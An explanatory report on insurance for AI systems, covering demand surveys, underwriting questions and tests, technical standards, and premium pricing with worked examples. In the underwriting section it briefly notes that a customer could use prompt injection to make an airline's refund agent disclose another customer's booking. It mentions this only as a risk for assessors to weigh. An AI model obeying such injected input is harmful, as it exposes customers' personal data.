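The best-known evidence of demand is the Geneva Association's survey of 600 insurance buyers in China, France, Germany, Japan, the UK and the US. Jia and colleagues report that more than 90% thought their business needed insurance against AI-related risks. Over two thirds said they would pay at least 10% more in premiums for it. Interest was strongest in the US and China, among medium-sized and large firms, and in sectors such as technology and finance.

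These answers don't show that 90% of firms would buy a policy for AI errors. The respondents' most common concern was cybersecurity, including AI-generated attacks, followed by liability to third parties, so many of them may mainly have wanted better cyber cover. The published summary doesn't say that they wanted a dedicated policy, although Armilla cites the survey as evidence that nine in ten buyers need "dedicated coverage for generative AI". Jia and colleagues think it remains to be seen whether standalone policies will catch on.

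People also tend to say they would buy insurance more readily in a survey than when they have to pay for it. A real buyer sees the price, the deductible and the exclusions, and can spend the same money on checking the chatbot's answers instead. The stated 10% may also buy little. If it refers to a firm's total premiums, a firm that spends $40,000 a year on insurance would be offering $4,000 more, less than half the cheapest assessment fee in the 2024 Armilla term sheet. Adverse selection may also make insurers reluctant to sell to the keenest buyers.

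Companies may buy AI cover more because their customers demand it than because they worry about AI in general. Armilla's *AI Insurance* describes three unnamed companies that needed proof of AI cover to complete a sale: a voice-agent start-up selling to a call centre, a maker of image and video models pursuing its first seven-figure contract, and a supplier to a large pharmaceutical company. Armilla chose the examples and profits if vendors believe them, but the motive is plausible. Such a vendor may care more about having a certificate to show its customer than about what the policy would pay.

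### How much insurers have sold

None of the main sellers appears to have published the number of AI policies it has sold, the premiums it has collected or the claims it has paid. Bertram told The Royal Gazette that there was already claims experience for guarantees of this kind, but the article gives no figures. Armilla says it has drawn on more than 500 AI evaluations, but some of the systems evaluated may never have been insured. The sellers' client lists can also overlap. Munich Re and Armilla AI (2025) both name MKIII, which has a loan decision model for credit unions, as a user of their cover.

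Indirect evidence suggests that the market is small but growing. *AI Insurance Takes a Step Toward Becoming a Market* (Banham, 2022) reports that aiSure "found few takers" after its launch in 2018, but that business later picked up and Munich Re formed a dedicated AI insurance team in 2021. Reuters (2025) described AI insurance as still in a "rapid prototyping phase", and Testudo's George Lewin-Smith called generative AI cover a "fairly unique niche" in an interview with S&P Global. *Does AI need its own insurance market?* (Snape, 2026) reports that dedicated policies were becoming more common by October 2026, but that much of the exposure was still spread across cyber, E&O, D&O and other existing policies.

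Armilla quotes a 2024 prediction by the research firm IDC that 90% of AI vendors, and half of the large companies that build their own AI, will use insurance-backed performance guarantees by 2028. Armilla doesn't say how many use them now, but the small number of named clients suggests that the share is still far below 90%.

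## How do underwriters assess an AI system and the people who run it?

Before an insurer sells one of these policies, an underwriter decides whether to accept the applicant and on what terms. For example, an airline might want liability cover for a new AI customer-service agent. The agent runs on a large provider's model, answers questions about fares, looks up bookings and can pay refunds of up to $500 without human approval. The underwriter needs some idea of how often the agent will be wrong and what its mistakes could cost.

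Underwriters get most of their information about an AI system and the people who run it from the proposal form, a questionnaire the buyer completes when applying. An insurer may also test the system or accept a certificate from someone else who has tested it.

### What application forms ask

Some insurers ask very little about AI. Philadelphia Indemnity, a US insurer, asks applicants what percentage of their revenue comes from "artificial intelligence software/services" and whether they use "Generative AI in producing original content", according to Law360's *Best Practices For AI Disclosures In Insurance Applications*. The airline sells flights, so its answer to the first question would be zero. The second question gives advertising and branding as examples, so a manager could reasonably decide that replies about refunds don't count, and the underwriter might never learn that the agent exists.

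Technology companies filling out At-Bay's *Technology & Cyber Short Insurance Application* (2026) tick the needs their products address. "AI (Artificial Intelligence) generated content" is one of ten options, along with training and hardware design. An underwriter can learn from that tick that a product generates content, but not whether anyone checks the content before a customer sees it.

George Lewin-Smith told S&P Global that Testudo can also quote a price within an hour, using only high-level information about the customer's business, its base model provider and how it applies the model. A quick quote suits small buyers, who won't pay for an audit. But Trout and colleagues point out that two systems built on the same model can fail at very different rates, depending on their safeguards, their instructions and how they retrieve data. An insurer that knows the model provider therefore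 learns little about whether the airline's agent will state the refund rules correctly.

Professional firms seem to face more questions. One law firm owner told the Law Gazette that the insurer had asked on its renewal form about AI policies, risk plans and what staff were doing with the technology. "I'm not sure I had all the right answers," the owner said. *AI risks* (2025), by the New Zealand law firm MinterEllisonRuddWatts, describes the firm's visit to its professional indemnity insurers in London (professional indemnity is the British term for professional E&O). The insurers all wanted to discuss AI. Their main concerns were whether firms check what AI produces and whether staff put confidential client data into tools that the firm doesn't control.

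Lawyers who advise insurers have proposed longer lists of questions. Hopkins would ask who checks the output and what their qualifications are, what training users get, and whether clients have consented to the use of their data. Browne Jacobson's *Questions professional indemnity insurers should be asking about their clients' AI usage* adds questions for particular professions. A construction firm, for example, would have to explain how it ensures that an AI tool notices when two building materials are safe separately but not together. Specific questions like this are probably more useful than asking whether output is checked, since almost every applicant will say yes. These lists are suggestions and don't show what insurers actually ask.

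### Questions about the system

Trout and colleagues list what an underwriter should find out about an AI agent. Applied to the airline, the main questions are these.

| Question | Why it matters for the airline |
|---|---|
| Who sees the output? | Customers may act on an answer before any employee reads it |
| Does the system advise or act? | A wrong answer may lead to a claim later, but a wrong refund costs money immediately |
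| Which tools and data can it reach? | Booking records contain personal data, and access to payments lets an error move money |
| How open-ended is its task? | The airline publishes its fare rules, but there is no answer key for "help me plan my trip" |
| Who reviews its work, and when? | An employee who approves refunds can prevent a loss, while one who reads transcripts a week later can only discover it |

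One test of an agent's permissions is the "rule of two", which Trout and colleagues define as letting an agent do at most two of three things: process untrusted input, access non-public data, and communicate externally or make material changes. The airline's agent does all three, because it reads whatever customers type, looks up their bookings and pays refunds. A customer could therefore use a prompt injection to try to make it disclose someone else's booking. Leung and colleagues similarly argue that agents combining private data, untrusted content and outside communication need better controls before they need insurance.

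The rule helps against attacks but does little to prevent ordinary errors. A chatbot that can only read customers' questions and reply from public web pages easily satisfies the rule, but it could still give Moffatt the wrong refund policy.

Human review is also hard to assess with a yes-or-no question. An employee who approves 200 refunds an hour spends an average of 18 seconds on each. Trout and colleagues would ideally have underwriters see how often reviewers override the system. This would help, but a reviewer who never overrides the agent may have stopped reading its output, or the agent may be excellent. The Lloyd's Market Association, which represents the firms that underwrite at Lloyd's, also notes that a business can't get the full benefit of AI if people must constantly supervise its output. The airline, for example, bought the agent partly so that it could employ fewer people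 to answer questions.

### Questions about the organisation

Trout and colleagues think some of the most useful information is about the people in charge. An underwriter would ask who is responsible for AI risk, whether that person can explain the agent's main safeguards, and what powers and track record they have. If an airline's head of AI risk can't switch off a malfunctioning agent over a weekend, the airline has a weak control, however good its written policy is.

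The underwriter may also ask for documents such as pre-release test results, an incident response plan, and evidence that the airline can return to an earlier version of the agent if a new one causes problems. Logs of the agent's inputs, outputs and tool use matter too, because after a loss there may be no other way to establish what the agent did. Incident logs are harder to interpret, because an airline that has recorded 40 near misses looks worse than one that has recorded none, although the second may not have looked for them. If underwriters charge more when the log is long, applicants will learn to record fewer incidents.

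Contracts with suppliers deserve more attention than they usually get. An insurer that pays a claim can often try to recover the money from whoever caused the loss, such as the company that built the AI agent. But suppliers usually limit their liability, and Browne Jacobson warns that professional indemnity policies commonly exclude claims where the policyholder's contracts restrict the insurer's right of recovery. A firm that accepts its supplier's standard terms could therefore lose cover for an AI error, even though the exclusion doesn't mention AI. An insurer that doesn't intend this may need to amend the policy.

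Many businesses could not truthfully give underwriters satisfactory answers. MinterEllisonRuddWatts cites a 2024 survey by the technology company Datacom in which only 13% of businesses using AI had audit and governance frameworks for it, and 33% gave staff awareness training.

Law360 warns that a wrong answer on an application could lead an insurer to deny a claim or rescind the policy, which means cancelling it as though it had never existed. This is a particular danger with AI because Philadelphia Indemnity's application doesn't meaningfully define the term, suppliers add AI features to ordinary software, and an accurate answer can be out of date within months. Law360 advises applicants to agree a definition with the insurer, date their answers, and say so if a supplier won't disclose its own use of AI.

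An online *AI Software Insurance Underwriting Application* requires a senior member of staff to check with other managers and disclose everything relevant. That is reasonable, but the managers may all be unaware that, for example, a chatbot was added to the marketing department's software last month.

### How confident are underwriters?

The Lloyd's Market Association surveyed its members in mid-2025 and received 144 responses, 94% of them from underwriters. Of the respondents, 45% considered policyholders' management of AI risk adequate to reduce the risk to an acceptable level in most cases, 37% considered it adequate to reduce the risk of a severe loss, and 18% considered it inadequate. Trout and colleagues count only the 45% when they cite this survey. Counting both favourable answers would raise the share to 82% and strengthen their point about overconfidence.

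The survey is weak evidence about how policyholders behave. Many respondents found the questions difficult because insurers collect little data on AI use and often don't know whether a customer uses AI. The survey also defined AI broadly enough to include self-driving cars.

The results for individual kinds of loss come from very few people. The Association says no scenario received more than about 19 responses. In the professional indemnity scenario, where AI gives a client bad advice, 89% of respondents thought existing risk management was adequate and 11% thought it was inadequate. The percentages for this scenario fit a group of 19, so the 89% is probably 17 people. A third of respondents didn't know whether policyholders were testing their AI adequately. If the same people answered both questions, at least a fifth of them thought risk management was adequate without knowing whether the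 testing was adequate.

### What technical tests add

An underwriter who doesn't want to rely on the applicant's answers can ask for tests. Trout and colleagues describe four kinds, which the table lists roughly from least to most access required.

| Test | What it tells an underwriter | Access needed | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | How a model compares with others on standard tasks | The model, often through its public interface | The applicant's own rules, data and safeguards |
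| Performance evaluation | How often this system fails in normal use | A working copy of the system, and correct answers to mark it against | Rare failures, and uses that the testers didn't foresee |
| Red teaming | How badly the system can fail under deliberate pressure | A user's access at least, and preferably a test copy with the agent's instructions and tools | How often such failures will happen |
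| Fault injection | Whether a fault in one part spreads to others | Control over the parts of a test copy | Faults that the testers didn't think to introduce |

Benchmark results are the easiest evidence to get, because a model provider or researcher has often run the tests already. They can help an underwriter sort applications, but a model can get an excellent score for factual accuracy without having any information about the airline's bereavement policy.

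A performance evaluation is closer to what the underwriter wants. Suppose testers ask the airline's agent 1,000 typical questions and it gets 20 wrong. Its measured error rate is 2%, but with a sample that size, the true rate could easily be from about 1% to 3%. If customers ask 50,000 questions a month, the agent could give from about 500 to 1,500 wrong answers a month.

The average can also hide the errors that matter most. If five of the 1,000 test questions concern bereavement fares and the agent gets all five wrong, its score falls by half a percentage point, yet every customer who asks about those fares would get the wrong answer. An underwriter should therefore ask for results by topic. A repeated error like this is worse for an insurer than 20 unrelated ones, because the customers can all bring the same claim.

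Rare, expensive failures take far more testing to detect. An agent that makes a serious mistake in 1% of refunds has about a 5% chance of completing 300 test refunds without making one. If a coding agent deletes a database once in 50,000 tasks, an ordinary evaluation would almost certainly miss the problem.

Red teamers deliberately try to cause those failures, much as security testers try to break into a network. Their results give the underwriter some idea of how large a loss could be. Trout and colleagues recommend testing with long conversations as well as single requests, because safeguards that hold at first may weaken later. A payment system that refuses any payment above $500 is better evidence that a single loss is limited than testers' failure to make the agent pay more. Even with that limit, 5,000 wrong refunds of $500 would cost $2.5 million, so the underwriter should also ask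 whether there is a daily cap.

Fault injection, which Trout and colleagues call chaos testing, is most useful when several agents or tools work together. Testers might make the airline's fare database return a price of zero and see whether the refund agent stops and alerts someone or refunds the whole ticket. Netflix and other technology companies developed the method to test how reliable large computer systems are.

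The airline may resist deeper tests because it doesn't want outsiders to see its agent's instructions or its customers' data, and because a realistic test copy costs money to build. Trout and colleagues propose lower premiums for applicants who allow more access. By some estimates, more than 500 firms in the UK sell AI assurance, but few if any hold certifications from the national accreditation service, so an underwriter may also have to check whether the testers are competent.

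### Four standards and one wrong answer

A technical standard could spare each insurer from designing its own assessment. Trout and colleagues compare four, and their treatment of hallucination shows how different they are. (The ISO in ISO 42001 is the International Organization for Standardization, not the Insurance Services Office that drafts policy forms.)

| Standard | Issued by | Treatment of hallucination | Certification? | Revised |
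|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 42001 | International Organization for Standardization | No mention; a general requirement to define and document checks | Yes | Probably every five years |
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST, a US government agency | Named as "confabulation", with recommended safeguards | No | Every few years |
| STAR for AI | Cloud Security Alliance, a private body | A general control for invalid outputs | Yes | Unknown |
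| AIUC-1 | Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company | Specific safeguards and tests | Yes | Quarterly |

ISO 42001 mainly concerns how an organisation manages AI. It requires reliability testing but sets no pass mark, so in principle the airline could hold a certificate while its agent got one answer in ten wrong, provided it had defined and documented its checks. The certificate is still useful because it suggests that someone at the airline is responsible for the problem and has a procedure for it, which many applicants could not show.

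NIST's framework covers hallucination more specifically in a supplement on generative AI, but the whole framework is voluntary. STAR for AI gives detailed technical guidance and focuses on cybersecurity. Its control for invalid outputs would include hallucinations but prescribes no particular remedy.

AIUC-1 requires the most. To be certified, the airline would need safeguards such as a filter that checks whether a source document supports an answer, and citations that customers can see. Its AI agent would also have to meet set benchmarks in quarterly tests by a third party.

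*Moffatt* suggests that the two safeguards aren't equally valuable. The link in the chatbot's answer was already something like a citation, and it didn't prevent the misunderstanding. A filter that compared the answer with the linked page might have caught the mistake. Citations would help even less when a caller is talking to a voice agent, such as one from ElevenLabs. A business that buys a voice agent from any certified supplier should also ask how far the tests apply to its own version, because the agent may make different mistakes once it has been connected to the business's data and given new instructions.

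AIUC maintains AIUC-1 and sells insurance tied to it, and the comparison's lead author works there. Trout and colleagues disclose this conflict of interest, say they judged all four standards on the same criteria, and acknowledge that AIUC-1 is more rigid, more burdensome and "something of a moving target". Still, the choice of hallucination as the issue favours AIUC-1. It would look weaker on managing a failure at a cloud or model provider, because it has no controls for those suppliers, while STAR for AI addresses security across the AI supply chain.

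Trout and colleagues also argue that insurers have better incentives than ordinary assurance firms, because insurers pay when an assessment is wrong. The argument is sound for an insurer that carries the risk, but less clear for AIUC, which loses a sale if an applicant fails, while the insurers behind its policies pay the claims. AIUC would still have reason to be careful, because those insurers could withdraw their support after heavy losses.

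### Reaching a decision

Underwriters can't rely on a certificate alone, because the possible loss also depends on what the system is used for. Trout and colleagues compare a certified agent that trades securities for a brokerage with one that summarises internal documents at a law firm. Both might use the same model and safeguards, but a mistake by the trading agent could cost vastly more.

For the airline, the underwriter could refuse cover, accept the agent as it is, or ask for changes first. One sensible change would be to have an employee approve refunds above $100. That would bring the agent closer to the rule of two, though the agent could still make small payments without approval. MinterEllisonRuddWatts expects insurers to respond to poor answers with higher premiums, less cover, sublimits or exclusions, and thinks some may exclude losses from AI output that nobody adequately checked.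 That exclusion could remove most of the cover for an agent meant to answer customers without supervision.

Trout and colleagues suggest auditing in two rounds, with time between them for the applicant to fix the problems found in the first. This seems better than a single pass-or-fail audit, since the insurer gains a safer customer instead of rejecting the applicant. But it also tempts applicants to fix only what the auditors will test again.

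### When the system changes during the policy

Most business policies last a year, and the agent may change during that time. The model provider can update or withdraw the model, and the airline can rewrite the agent's instructions, connect it to a new tool or let it handle hotel bookings. Any of these changes could make the underwriter's test results obsolete. An update might well reduce errors overall, but the insurer wouldn't know without testing again.

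Quarterly tests catch a drop in accuracy sooner, but errors can still build up between tests. Suppose the provider changes the model two weeks after a test, and the agent's accuracy falls from 98% to 95%. At 50,000 questions a month, the airline's customers would receive about 3,800 extra wrong answers in the 11 weeks before the next test.

Continuous monitoring could catch such a change sooner. Trout and colleagues want insurers to partner with cloud companies and model providers, which already hold much of the relevant data. An insurer could then see which model version the airline uses, whether its content filters are on, how often the agent makes payments and whether human approval steps work as planned. It might also notice the agent drifting from fare questions into financial advice. Cyber insurers already use automated scans similarly.

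These partnerships are mostly a recommendation so far, and the airline might have good reasons to refuse. The data could reveal commercially sensitive details, and the insurer could use them to raise the price at renewal. Monitoring could also make it harder for the insurer to refuse claims. If the insurer saw in March that the airline had switched off a filter and did nothing about it, the airline could dispute the refusal of a June claim on those grounds. The data described here would also mostly show how the agent operates, not whether its answers are true. An agent can misstate the refund rules while all its filters are on and its activity looks normal.

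The policy wording determines what happens when the airline's safeguards lapse. Trout and colleagues note that an insurer could refuse a claim if the insured loses its certification, as can happen in cyber insurance with a security certificate. They see this as a way for insurers to approve policies faster. But a missed quarterly test could then endanger the cover the airline bought the certificate to obtain. Before signing, the airline should ask whether a lapse matters only if it contributed to the loss, and whether it must report updates by its model provider.

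### Do assessments predict claims?

An assessment helps an insurer select customers only if those who do well on it later have fewer or smaller claims. Trout and colleagues present test results as a substitute for missing claims data, but they say insurers still have to learn which controls reduce losses and which evaluation methods are most predictive. They expect insurers to learn this from early audits. They therefore support performance evaluations mainly by reasoning that a system which fails more often in realistic tests should also fail more often in use.

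Not every error leads to a claim. A chatbot that makes 1,000 trivial mistakes about baggage sizes may produce no claims, while one that makes 50 mistakes about refunds may produce a class action. Claims also depend on whether customers notice an error, whether the law gives them a remedy and how quickly the business puts things right. The answers to an underwriter's questions about complaints and incident plans could therefore predict claims better than a technical score.

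Showing that these assessments predict claims would take a lot of policies. If an insurer covered 500 firms that scored well and 500 that scored badly, and the true yearly chance of a claim was 1% in the first group and 2% in the second, it would expect five claims from the first and ten from the second. Even if the scores were useless, chance would produce a split at least that uneven about 30% of the time. With 10,000 firms divided the same way, the insurer would expect 50 claims and 100, and chance would be very unlikely to produce that split. The market is probably still too small for that, and the systems would change while an insurer waited for enough claims.

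Insurers also tend to reject the applicants who do worst, so they never see those applicants' claims. If a certificate is a condition of cover, the insurer has no uncertified policyholders to compare with the certified ones. It could compare high and low scorers among the firms it accepts, but careful firms may score well and also handle complaints well, so a low claims rate among high scorers wouldn't show that the standard's safeguards had prevented anything. An insurer could learn more by keeping every applicant's detailed results, including those from before any repairs, and checking them against later claims. It would learn faster by pooling those records with its competitors, but they may prefer to keep theirs private.

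## How is cover priced without a long loss history?

Insurers normally price a policy from past claims. Suppose an insurer covered 10,000 delivery vans last year and paid 800 claims averaging $6,000. That is $480 a van, so the insurer starts next year's price there, adjusts it for rising repair costs, and adds its expenses and profit. Chance alone typically changes a total of around 800 claims by only 3% or 4%, so $480 is a fairly safe starting point.

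The method works because next year's vans and drivers will be much like last year's. Insurers usually sell small limits for a new risk and raise them as claims data build up. Trout and colleagues argue that this won't work for AI agents, because the data will always describe older systems. They also think an insurer with more claims data than its rivals won't keep that advantage for long. Liability claims make the data older still, because a customer may sue a year after an error and settle two years after that, by which time the business has probably replaced the model several times.

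Old claims are still of some use in pricing. A new model can suddenly change a system's error rate, but legal fees and customers' readiness to complain change slowly. An insurer could therefore take the error rate from a recent test and the cost of a claim from older records, including records of human mistakes.

### The pricing formula

Trout and colleagues give a schematic formula:

Premium = (severity × probability × exposure × system × sector × accumulation) ÷ (1 − profit margin)

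The expected loss is severity (the cost of a typical incident) multiplied by probability (the chance of an incident per unit of use) and exposure (the amount of use). The system factor adjusts for features such as safeguards. The sector factor reflects where the system works, since an agent in financial services can do more damage than the same agent managing a shop's stock. The accumulation factor accounts for the possibility that one cause produces losses under many policies at once. Dividing the result by one minus the profit margin makes profit the chosen share of the premium.

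To estimate severity, Trout and colleagues would use incident records and the cost of similar mistakes that didn't involve AI. A data breach or bad financial advice costs much the same whether or not AI caused it. Red teaming can then give some idea of how bad the worst incidents might be. Ge and Zhu (2023), in *AI Liability Insurance With an Example in AI-Powered E-diagnosis System*, estimate severity without any claims data. They put the cost of a false positive Covid-19 test at 20% of a worker's daily pay for each day of quarantine, because one estimate put the productivity loss from working at home at about 20%. But this measures the harm to the worker, which may differ from the damages a court would award.

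Trout and colleagues estimate the probability of a loss from performance evaluations instead of claims records. An evaluation measures the current version of a particular system, whereas an industry average would hide the difference between a well-built agent and a carelessly built one.

### A worked premium

Suppose a retailer's AI customer-service agent handles 2,000,000 conversations a year, and testers find six harmful errors in 3,000 test conversations. One in every 2,000 harmful errors leads to a claim, and each claim costs $5,000. These figures are invented.

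| Step | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate | 6 ÷ 3,000 | 0.2% |
| Harmful errors a year | 2,000,000 × 0.2% | 4,000 |
| Claims a year | 4,000 ÷ 2,000 | 2 |
| Expected loss | 2 × $5,000 | $10,000 |
| Adjusted for system (0.9), sector (1.2) and accumulation (1.5) | $10,000 × 0.9 × 1.2 × 1.5 | $16,200 |
| Premium with a 30% profit margin | $16,200 ÷ 0.7 | About $23,100 |

That is a little over one cent per conversation. A real premium would have to be higher because the formula omits expenses such as brokers' commission and claims handling. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout 2025), an earlier article by the lead author alone, says that insurers typically aim for a loss ratio of 40% to 60%. For $16,200 in expected claims, that range implies a premium between $27,000 and $40,500. Testing also costs money, and even the cheapest assessment on Armilla's 2024 term sheet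 cost as much as the expected loss here.

The system factor can also count a safeguard twice. If an output filter helped the agent make only six errors in the test, the measured error rate already reflects the filter, and a 10% discount for having one would credit the retailer for it again. The discount makes more sense for a safeguard that the test couldn't measure, such as staff who check large refunds afterwards.

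### What 3,000 test conversations can show

The test may, by chance, have found too few errors. If the agent's true error rate were 0.39%, a test of this size would find six or fewer errors only about 5% of the time. This rate is called the one-sided 95% upper bound, and at that rate the premium would be about $45,600, nearly double. The test could equally have found too many errors. At the corresponding lower bound of about 0.09%, the premium would be roughly $10,100.

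An insurer that charges for the upper bound of the error rate protects itself but may lose the customer to one that charges for the measured rate. Suppose the true rate is 0.2%, and five insurers each test 3,000 conversations and price from the result. The insurer that finds the fewest errors will typically find about three instead of the expected six, and so quote half the right price. The retailer will probably buy from that insurer, an outcome economists call the winner's curse.

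A perfect score doesn't justify a premium of zero either. The upper bound after 3,000 conversations without an error is close to 0.1%, and that rate would still mean 2,000 harmful errors and one expected claim a year. (A handy approximation is to divide three by the number of tests.)

More testing can lower the upper bound on the error rate. With 60 errors in 30,000 conversations, the bound would fall to about 0.25%, and the cautious premium would be only about a quarter higher than the one in the table. But these bounds assume that the test conversations are a random sample of real ones and that the testers mark them correctly. If the testers miss half the harmful errors, the true rate is twice the measured rate, however many conversations they run.

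### From error to claim

The weakest number in the example is the one claim for every 2,000 harmful errors. The premium would be about $231,000 if the true figure were one in 200, and about $2,300 if it were one in 20,000. By comparison, allowing for the chance that the test result was lucky nearly doubled the price.

A test can't measure this number because nobody in it loses money, complains or hires a lawyer. Public records don't help much, since deployers barely appear in the loss history that Sellers describes. The best evidence would probably come from matching a business's logs and complaints with its later claims, but few businesses will have enough claims for this to be useful. This retailer would expect only two claims a year, so a retailer with no claims and another with four could easily have equally good agents.

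The average cost of a claim has a similar problem, because rare, large claims can dominate it. Suppose one claim in 1,000 becomes a $5 million class action and the rest still cost $5,000. The average nearly doubles, to about $10,000. An insurer with 100 customers like this retailer would see such a claim about once every five years, so it could undercharge for several years and still look very profitable.

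Sellers of AI cover tend to emphasise what they can test. Karthik Ramakrishnan, Armilla's chief executive, says in Reuters' *Insurtech Armilla says it can underwrite AI exposure* (2025) that the company can "project out the probability of that model failing". That may well be true, but a liability insurer also needs to know how many failures will lead to claims.

### How Munich Re prices a guarantee

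A performance guarantee largely avoids this problem, because the contract defines failure and the customer doesn't have to sue. Munich Re can therefore concentrate on how well the system performs. According to its Frequently Asked Questions, the company first examines how the developer built the model and looks for likely sources of trouble, such as unrepresentative training data. It then uses historical performance data to estimate how likely the model is to underperform.

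*Insuring AI* (Prosiegel, 2023), a set of slides by a Munich Re underwriter, lists what the company looks at in those data, including stress-test results and how performance varies over time and between subsets of the data. The cover is for errors "above expectation", so a steady, predictable error rate costs the insurer nothing. Michael Berger, who then headed Munich Re's AI insurance team, says in Computer Weekly's *Munich Re sees strong growth in AI insurance* that the idea comes from reinsurance. A reinsurer expects an insurer to pay a certain level of claims and studies how far the actual loss ratio fluctuates.

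Munich Re says that premiums depend on the quality of the model and the stability of its performance, but its public material doesn't give a rate. An invented example shows why stability matters. Two airlines each have a chatbot that answers 98.6% of fare questions correctly in an average month, and both want a guarantee of 98%. Monthly accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points for the first chatbot and 0.6 for the second. If the monthly figures follow a bell curve, the first chatbot misses the target in about 2% of months. The second misses it in about 16%, and its misses are larger on average. If the guarantee pays for each wrong answer beyond the permitted 2%, its expected cost is about 20 times as high for the second chatbot.

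Real performance data may not follow a bell curve. *Distribution-free risk assessment of regression-based machine learning algorithms* (Singh, Sarna and colleagues, 2023) describes a way to estimate a model's failure rate without assuming one. Four of its six authors worked at Munich Re. Suppose a valuation model must come within $30,000 of a property's sale price. The insurer takes 999 sales that the developer didn't use for training and finds that the model missed by more than $30,000 on 19 of them. The method adds one imaginary sale and counts it as a miss, which gives an estimated failure rate of 20 in 1,000, or 2%.

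Singh and colleagues prove that an estimate of this kind is at least as high as the true failure rate when averaged over all the test sets the insurer might have drawn. But any one test set can still give too low an estimate by chance. The 2% is also an average across all properties, so the model could be much worse at valuing farmhouses.

*An In-Depth Examination of Risk Assessment in Multi-Class Classification Algorithms* (2024) applies a similar approach to models that sort things into categories. Munich Re cites both papers and says it can now price a model's performance risk automatically, in real time. The papers cover models that produce numbers or categories, however, whereas a chatbot produces free text. For generative AI, Munich Re would use the guarantee's definition of a hallucination to mark each output as a pass or a fail. Familiar statistics then apply, but the price depends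 on how well that definition separates passes from fails.

Munich Re describes its AI cover as suited to events that are frequent and not very severe. These are also the events that a test of a few thousand cases can measure.

### When live use differs from the test

Suppose 2,700 of the retailer's 3,000 test conversations were simple and 300 were complicated, and the agent made three harmful errors in each group. Its error rate was about 0.1% on simple conversations and 1% on complicated ones. If complicated conversations make up 40% of live use, instead of the 10% in the test, the overall error rate is about 0.47% and the premium should be about $54,000, even though the agent hasn't changed.

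Statisticians call this covariate shift, and Singh and colleagues show how to correct for it. They weight each test case by how common that kind of input is in live use divided by how common it was in the test. Here each complicated conversation gets a weight of four and each simple one a weight of two thirds. The correction needs test examples of each kind of input, so it can't account for questions of a kind the testers never asked. The new estimate is less certain than the original 0.2% because it depends mostly on the three errors in complicated conversations.

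Prosiegel separates this from concept drift, in which the right answer changes. If the retailer shortens its refund period in March, an answer that was correct in February becomes wrong, and reweighting old test results will not show how the agent performs after the change. Singh and colleagues' method assumes that the correct answer to a given input stays the same.

Insurers deal with some of this through the contract. Berger says in Emerj's *Creating Insurance Policies for AI Applications with Munich Re's Michael Berger* that Munich Re can't guarantee performance outside the uses it has agreed with the client. This keeps the price closer to the evidence, but the customer bears any loss from new uses its staff find for the tool.

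### Usage, revenue or headcount

Insurers typically measure exposure by revenue or company size. Trout and colleagues call these measures crude and would prefer to measure AI usage directly, for example by the number of requests a business sends to a model.

Headcount may be the worst of the three for this purpose. If the retailer replaces 200 call-centre staff with an AI agent, its headcount falls while its exposure to AI errors rises. Ge and Zhu make a related point about medical scans. They cite average diagnosis times of 0.744 minutes with AI and 3.623 minutes for a doctor, so a faulty system could affect almost five times as many patients as an error-prone doctor in the same period.

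Revenue is a better guide to what a mistake might cost, since a wrong answer about a $2 million order can cost more than one about a $20 shirt. But two retailers with the same sales can use AI to very different extents. Charging both the same amount makes the light user subsidise the heavy one, and Trout and colleagues think usage-based prices would make cover affordable for more light users.

Usage also changes quickly. If the retailer's conversations rose to 4.5 times their current number, matching the growth rate in AIUC's usage index, the expected loss would rise from $10,000 to $45,000, almost twice the flat premium of $23,100, before any adjustment for system, sector or accumulation. An insurer could instead charge a deposit and settle the difference at the end of the year based on actual usage, as US insurers commonly do with payroll for workers' compensation.

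The unit of usage also matters, because model providers often charge by the token, a fragment of text, and a new model may use many more tokens to answer the same question. The number of conversations is probably a better guide, and the number of conversations about refunds is probably better still. The retailer could also route some of its traffic through a provider the insurer can't see.

Ge and Zhu price cover by multiplying the number of users by the loss from an error plus an allowance for uncertainty about how AI systems behave. They expect this uncertainty to shrink as people learn more, and suggest adjusting premiums to match. This seems reasonable for a diagnostic tool that stays the same for years, but the insurer may have to keep charging for uncertainty when it covers an agent whose model changes every few months.

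### What AI cover actually costs

The main sellers don't appear to publish their rates or typical deductibles. The closest thing to a public price is on Armilla's 2024 warranty term sheet, where the premium works out at 3% to 5% of the limit. If the insurers expect to pay out half of the premium in claims, that is equivalent to one full limit for every 40 to 67 warranties they sell. However, this rate is for a limited refund, so it is a poor guide to the price of liability cover.

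Trout gives a higher figure for a policy that doesn't exist yet. After talking to insurers, he suggests that a few might cover catastrophic risks at a leading AI developer, up to a limit of a few hundred million dollars, for about 6% to 10% of that limit. On a $300 million policy, the premium would be $18 million to $30 million. The rate for a shop insuring a chatbot would probably be very different.

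A page for Munich Re's *Generating content with AI* summarises a Financial Times report on cover for US mortgage lenders that use AI to screen borrowers. The insurance would pay for "excess" defaults caused by the model's mistakes. This cover depends on credible data and an expected error rate. Some insurers remain cautious about taking on the risk for years at a time. The summary doesn't include a price.

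Evidence on discounts comes from other kinds of insurance. Trout and colleagues say that premiums for nuclear plants have differed by up to about 40% depending on engineers' safety reports, and that cyber insurers offer up to 25% off for excellent security. They want AI insurers to offer similarly large discounts, but don't cite any that already do.

### Is the price mostly judgement?

A sceptic could say that the formula makes guesses look like calculations. In the retailer's case, only the error rate came from the test. Somebody had to choose the three adjustment factors and the rate at which errors become claims. Raising each of the three factors by a third would make the premium about 2.4 times as large, and there is no claims record to show which premium is right.

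The law professor Daniel Schwarcz and the cybersecurity policy scholar Josephine Wolff raise a related objection. Drawing on the history of cyber insurance, they argue that insurers will find it very hard to price the risk of a particular AI company, though they expect premiums to reflect simple measures such as the scale of its operations and the sector it serves. Trout accepts that the problem is serious but replies that such crude measures can keep an insurer's losses under control. These measures also make a business pay more as it uses more AI, but they don't reward a careful business over a careless one of the same size.

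Trout's best example of pricing on thin data is nuclear power. After a 1957 law required US plants to carry insurance and provided government support for very large losses, insurers formed a pool to cover the plants. The pool inspects each site and can add a surcharge to its premium. According to a 1981 study of those premiums, insurers were charging as if serious damage to a reactor core would happen about once in every 400 reactor-years. The latest government-commissioned study at the time had put it at once in 20,000. With 70 reactors running, the insurers' figure implies an accident about every six years, compared with one about every 290 years under the government-commissioned estimate. Trout reports that a 1992 review of actual incidents found the insurers' figure more accurate.

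This is good evidence that insurers can sometimes judge a rare risk better than official experts, but the comparison may overstate their advantage. The government's estimate dates from 1975 and the study of premiums from 1981, two years after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, so the insurers may have learned from an accident that the official experts hadn't seen. A premium also covers expenses and uncertainty, so the accident rate a researcher infers from it depends on how much they subtract for these.

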